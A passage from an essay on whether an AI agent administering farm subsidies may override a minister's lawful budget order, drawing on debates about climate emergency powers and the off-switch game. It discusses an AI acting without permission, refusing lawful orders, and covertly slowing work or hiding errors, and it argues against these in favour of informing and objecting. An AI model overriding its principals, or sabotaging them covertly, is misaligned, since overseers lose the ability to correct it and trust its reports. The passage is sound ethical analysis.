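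If climate change is a threat of this kind, the same reasoning might allow a government to restrict meat, censor climate disinformation, or overturn a referendum that rejected a carbon tax. Mittiga calls his argument a warning rather than an endorsement, since governments that act early won't need such powers. He also suggests that the measures must be necessary, have a reasonable chance of success, and go no further than the emergency requires.

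Lazar and Wallace (2025) reply in *Resisting the Authoritarian Temptation* that a crisis is not always an emergency in the legal sense. Emergency powers are for dangers that arise suddenly and pass, when there is no time to make laws in the ordinary way. Climate change is urgent and dangerous, but parliaments have had decades to legislate. In their view, people who call for emergency rule believe that democracy will not act, rather than that it cannot, and want to overrule it. The farm case fits, because parliament could cut the payments in any year's budget.

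*How to Confront No Ordinary Danger* (Mittiga, 2025) answers with an analogy in which scientists find an asteroid that will probably hit the Earth by the end of the century, and only decades of work can stop it. The danger isn't sudden and the work isn't brief, but it would be odd to deny that this is an emergency. That seems right about the meaning of "emergency". However, a government with decades to stop an asteroid also has time to pass laws about it, so the analogy justifies immediate action more than it justifies bypassing parliament.

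The two sides also disagree about whether democracies get better results on climate. Lazar and Wallace say they do, while Mittiga replied in January 2025 that the research was too thin to show an advantage for either system. Later that year, Bernauer and Böhmelt (2025), in *Does democratic backsliding undermine climate policy?*, reported that liberal democracies tend to have stricter climate policies and have cut emissions more than autocracies. But they found no evidence so far that democratic erosion weakens climate policy, so it is unclear how much of the difference democracy itself explains. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that government type is not the main constraint, because fossil fuel interests can capture both democracies and autocracies.

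Concentrated power can also keep a ruler from learning the facts. Lazar and Wallace describe Chinese officials who turned off air-quality monitors when pollution rose, or placed them where the air was clean. In a thought experiment, Mueller (2023) imagines a climate dictator who restricts academic freedom after scientists call his policies too weak. An AI agent known for overruling ministries could also be misinformed. If agriculture officials knew that it would cut their payments whenever it judged them to be failing, they would have a strong incentive to report that the meadows were in good condition even when they were not.

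### Would an AI agent meet the conditions for emergency power?

The farm agent would struggle to meet even Mittiga's conditions. Overriding the minister isn't necessary while the agent can still warn the cabinet or ask it to reconsider. The override is also unlikely to succeed, since officials who discovered the missing payments could restore them and switch the agent off. A cut of 90 million might count as proportionate if the meadows were in enough danger, but the harm falls far short of the collapse Mittiga has in mind. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Climate Change as Political Catastrophe*, a review of his later book, points out that the justification depends more on the moral argument when the threat is less than catastrophic.

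Lazar and Wallace add that no country could show that authoritarian climate policy was necessary unless other large emitters adopted it too, because no country can stabilise the climate alone. This objection applies even more strongly to one ministry's software. It is weaker for nature conservation, since a country can save its own meadows whatever its neighbours do.

Mittiga's theory also gives emergency powers to governments. It says that a government which fails to take adequate climate action is illegitimate. Even if an AI system therefore owed such a government no obedience, it wouldn't follow that the system had the right to decide in the government's place. Mittiga would transfer authority to citizens. He favours disruptive protest and citizens' assemblies that have legal power and whose members are ideally chosen by lot.

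### What else could the agent do?

The agent has several options besides obeying silently or taking control. The table shows how each would work after the minister orders 380 million.

| Response | What the agent does | Who then decides the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows how far 380 million is from the promise, and which meadows are at risk | The minister |
| Object | Advises against the order in writing and gives its reasons | The minister, with the objection on file |
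| Ask | Requests confirmation, or a cabinet decision if the rules allow one | The minister or the cabinet |
| Decline | Openly refuses to prepare the plan and hands back the work | The minister, who must find someone else to do it |
| Act without permission | Sends out 290 million | The agent |

All the arguments so far support informing the minister. In the off-switch game, the robot has to announce its plan before the human can judge it. The agent should include facts that count against its own view, such as the number of small farms that depend on the payments, because the minister can correct its mistakes only if she can see them.

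The case for objecting is nearly as strong. An objection gives the minister the agent's judgement as well as the facts, and makes it harder for her to claim later that nobody warned her. The agent should normally object once, to the total, because if it attached the same protest to each of 40,000 payments, it would be trying to wear officials down.

Asking is most useful when the order is unclear or the official may lack the authority to give it. Once the minister has heard the objection and confirmed 380 million, asking again is just delaying. The agent could still ask about something she hasn't considered, such as whether to hold back the few payments that would destroy a rare habitat until ecologists have inspected the sites.

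The arguments support refusing only some tasks. The agent should refuse to mislead parliament about the shortfall or to carry out a clearly illegal order, and a government may also have told its agents in advance to refuse certain treaty breaches. But the order to pay 380 million is lawful, and the minister gave it openly. An agent that refused every lawful order it thought unwise would have a veto over the budget.

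Even a justified refusal can give the agent control over the outcome. If the ministry has dismissed the staff who used to calculate the payments, nobody else can do the work, and the agent can block the payments by stopping. A ministry that wants its agent to be able to refuse should therefore keep another way of making them. The agent also has to refuse openly, because pretending to comply while working slowly, or hiding errors in the plan, would be acting without permission.

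None of the arguments supports sending out 290 million against the minister's order. Acting without permission is easier to defend when the principal has given no order and nobody is available to ask. For example, an agent that controls a flood gate might see the river rising at three in the morning and fail to reach anyone. If it opened the gate and reported this at once, officials would probably approve, and they could close the gate again. It would be better still if they had authorised this in advance.

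### Deference isn't neutral

Someone who favours overriding can fairly reply that an agent which defers still takes part in the outcome. If it pays out 380 million, it helps to drain the meadows, perhaps faster and with fewer mistakes than the old staff did. Mittiga makes the related argument that fossil fuel companies and large farming businesses have captured Western governments, so leaving decisions to the "proper authorities" means leaving them to the interests that caused the problem.

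This is true. In the off-switch game, if the minister judges no better than a coin toss, deferring is worth 2 and acting alone is worth 4. But a designer has to choose a rule before knowing which ministers judge that badly, and the same rule will apply to many ministers.

Suppose ten ministries use the same agent. In eight, ministers are wrong 10 per cent of the time, so asking them is worth 6.8. In the other two, ministers are wrong half the time, so asking is worth 2. Acting alone is worth 4 everywhere. Overriding only the two bad ministries would raise the total by 4, but each good ministry overridden by mistake would lower it by 2.8. One such mistake would leave a small gain, and two would leave a loss. Because all ten ministries run the same model, it might well misjudge all eight good ones in the same way, for a net loss of 18.4.

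These figures don't rule out every override. If most ministries were failing and the agent could reliably tell which, the calculation would favor overriding them, but it would still omit the later effects. Once ministries know that the agent may disobey them, they may stop giving it accurate information or stop using it. If it has learned to avoid correction, they may also be unable to stop it when it is wrong.

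### What lawful channels can do

Lazar and Wallace argue that democracy keeps political disputes open, because there is always another election, another round of policy or an appeal to a court. In *A Reply to Our Critics* (2025), they also say that they don't endorse existing institutions as they stand. An AI agent can't vote or bring a lawsuit, but it can make these channels work better for people who can. If parliament adopts a legal duty to compare budgets with targets, the agent could publish the figures each year for auditors, opposition parties and campaign groups. The agent shouldn't leak confidential papers to them, since that would be another way of acting without permission. Parliament could instead give it a protected way to alert the national auditor when officials tell it to falsify a report.

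Governments can also agree in advance on who may act when time is short. Lazar and Wallace describe how the Canadian province of British Columbia sidelined local knowledge when it fought the 2017 wildfires. The Tsilhqot'in Nation, an Indigenous people who had long managed fires on their land, pressed the province to account for this. The province has since moved towards partnerships, still largely untested, in which local and provincial authorities settle their roles and practise their plans before a fire starts.

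A farm ministry could do something similar for irreversible losses. Parliament might authorise the agent to hold for 60 days any payment that threatens the last known site of a species, and to notify the agriculture and environment ministries. If ministers did nothing in that time, the payment would go ahead. This would protect the rarest meadows from hasty or careless decisions, but it wouldn't stop a minister who was determined to drain them.

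A government that wants to keep draining meadows may refuse to grant even this power. Citizens can then campaign, go to court or vote the government out, but may still lose. Some meadows that a disobedient agent might have saved would disappear.
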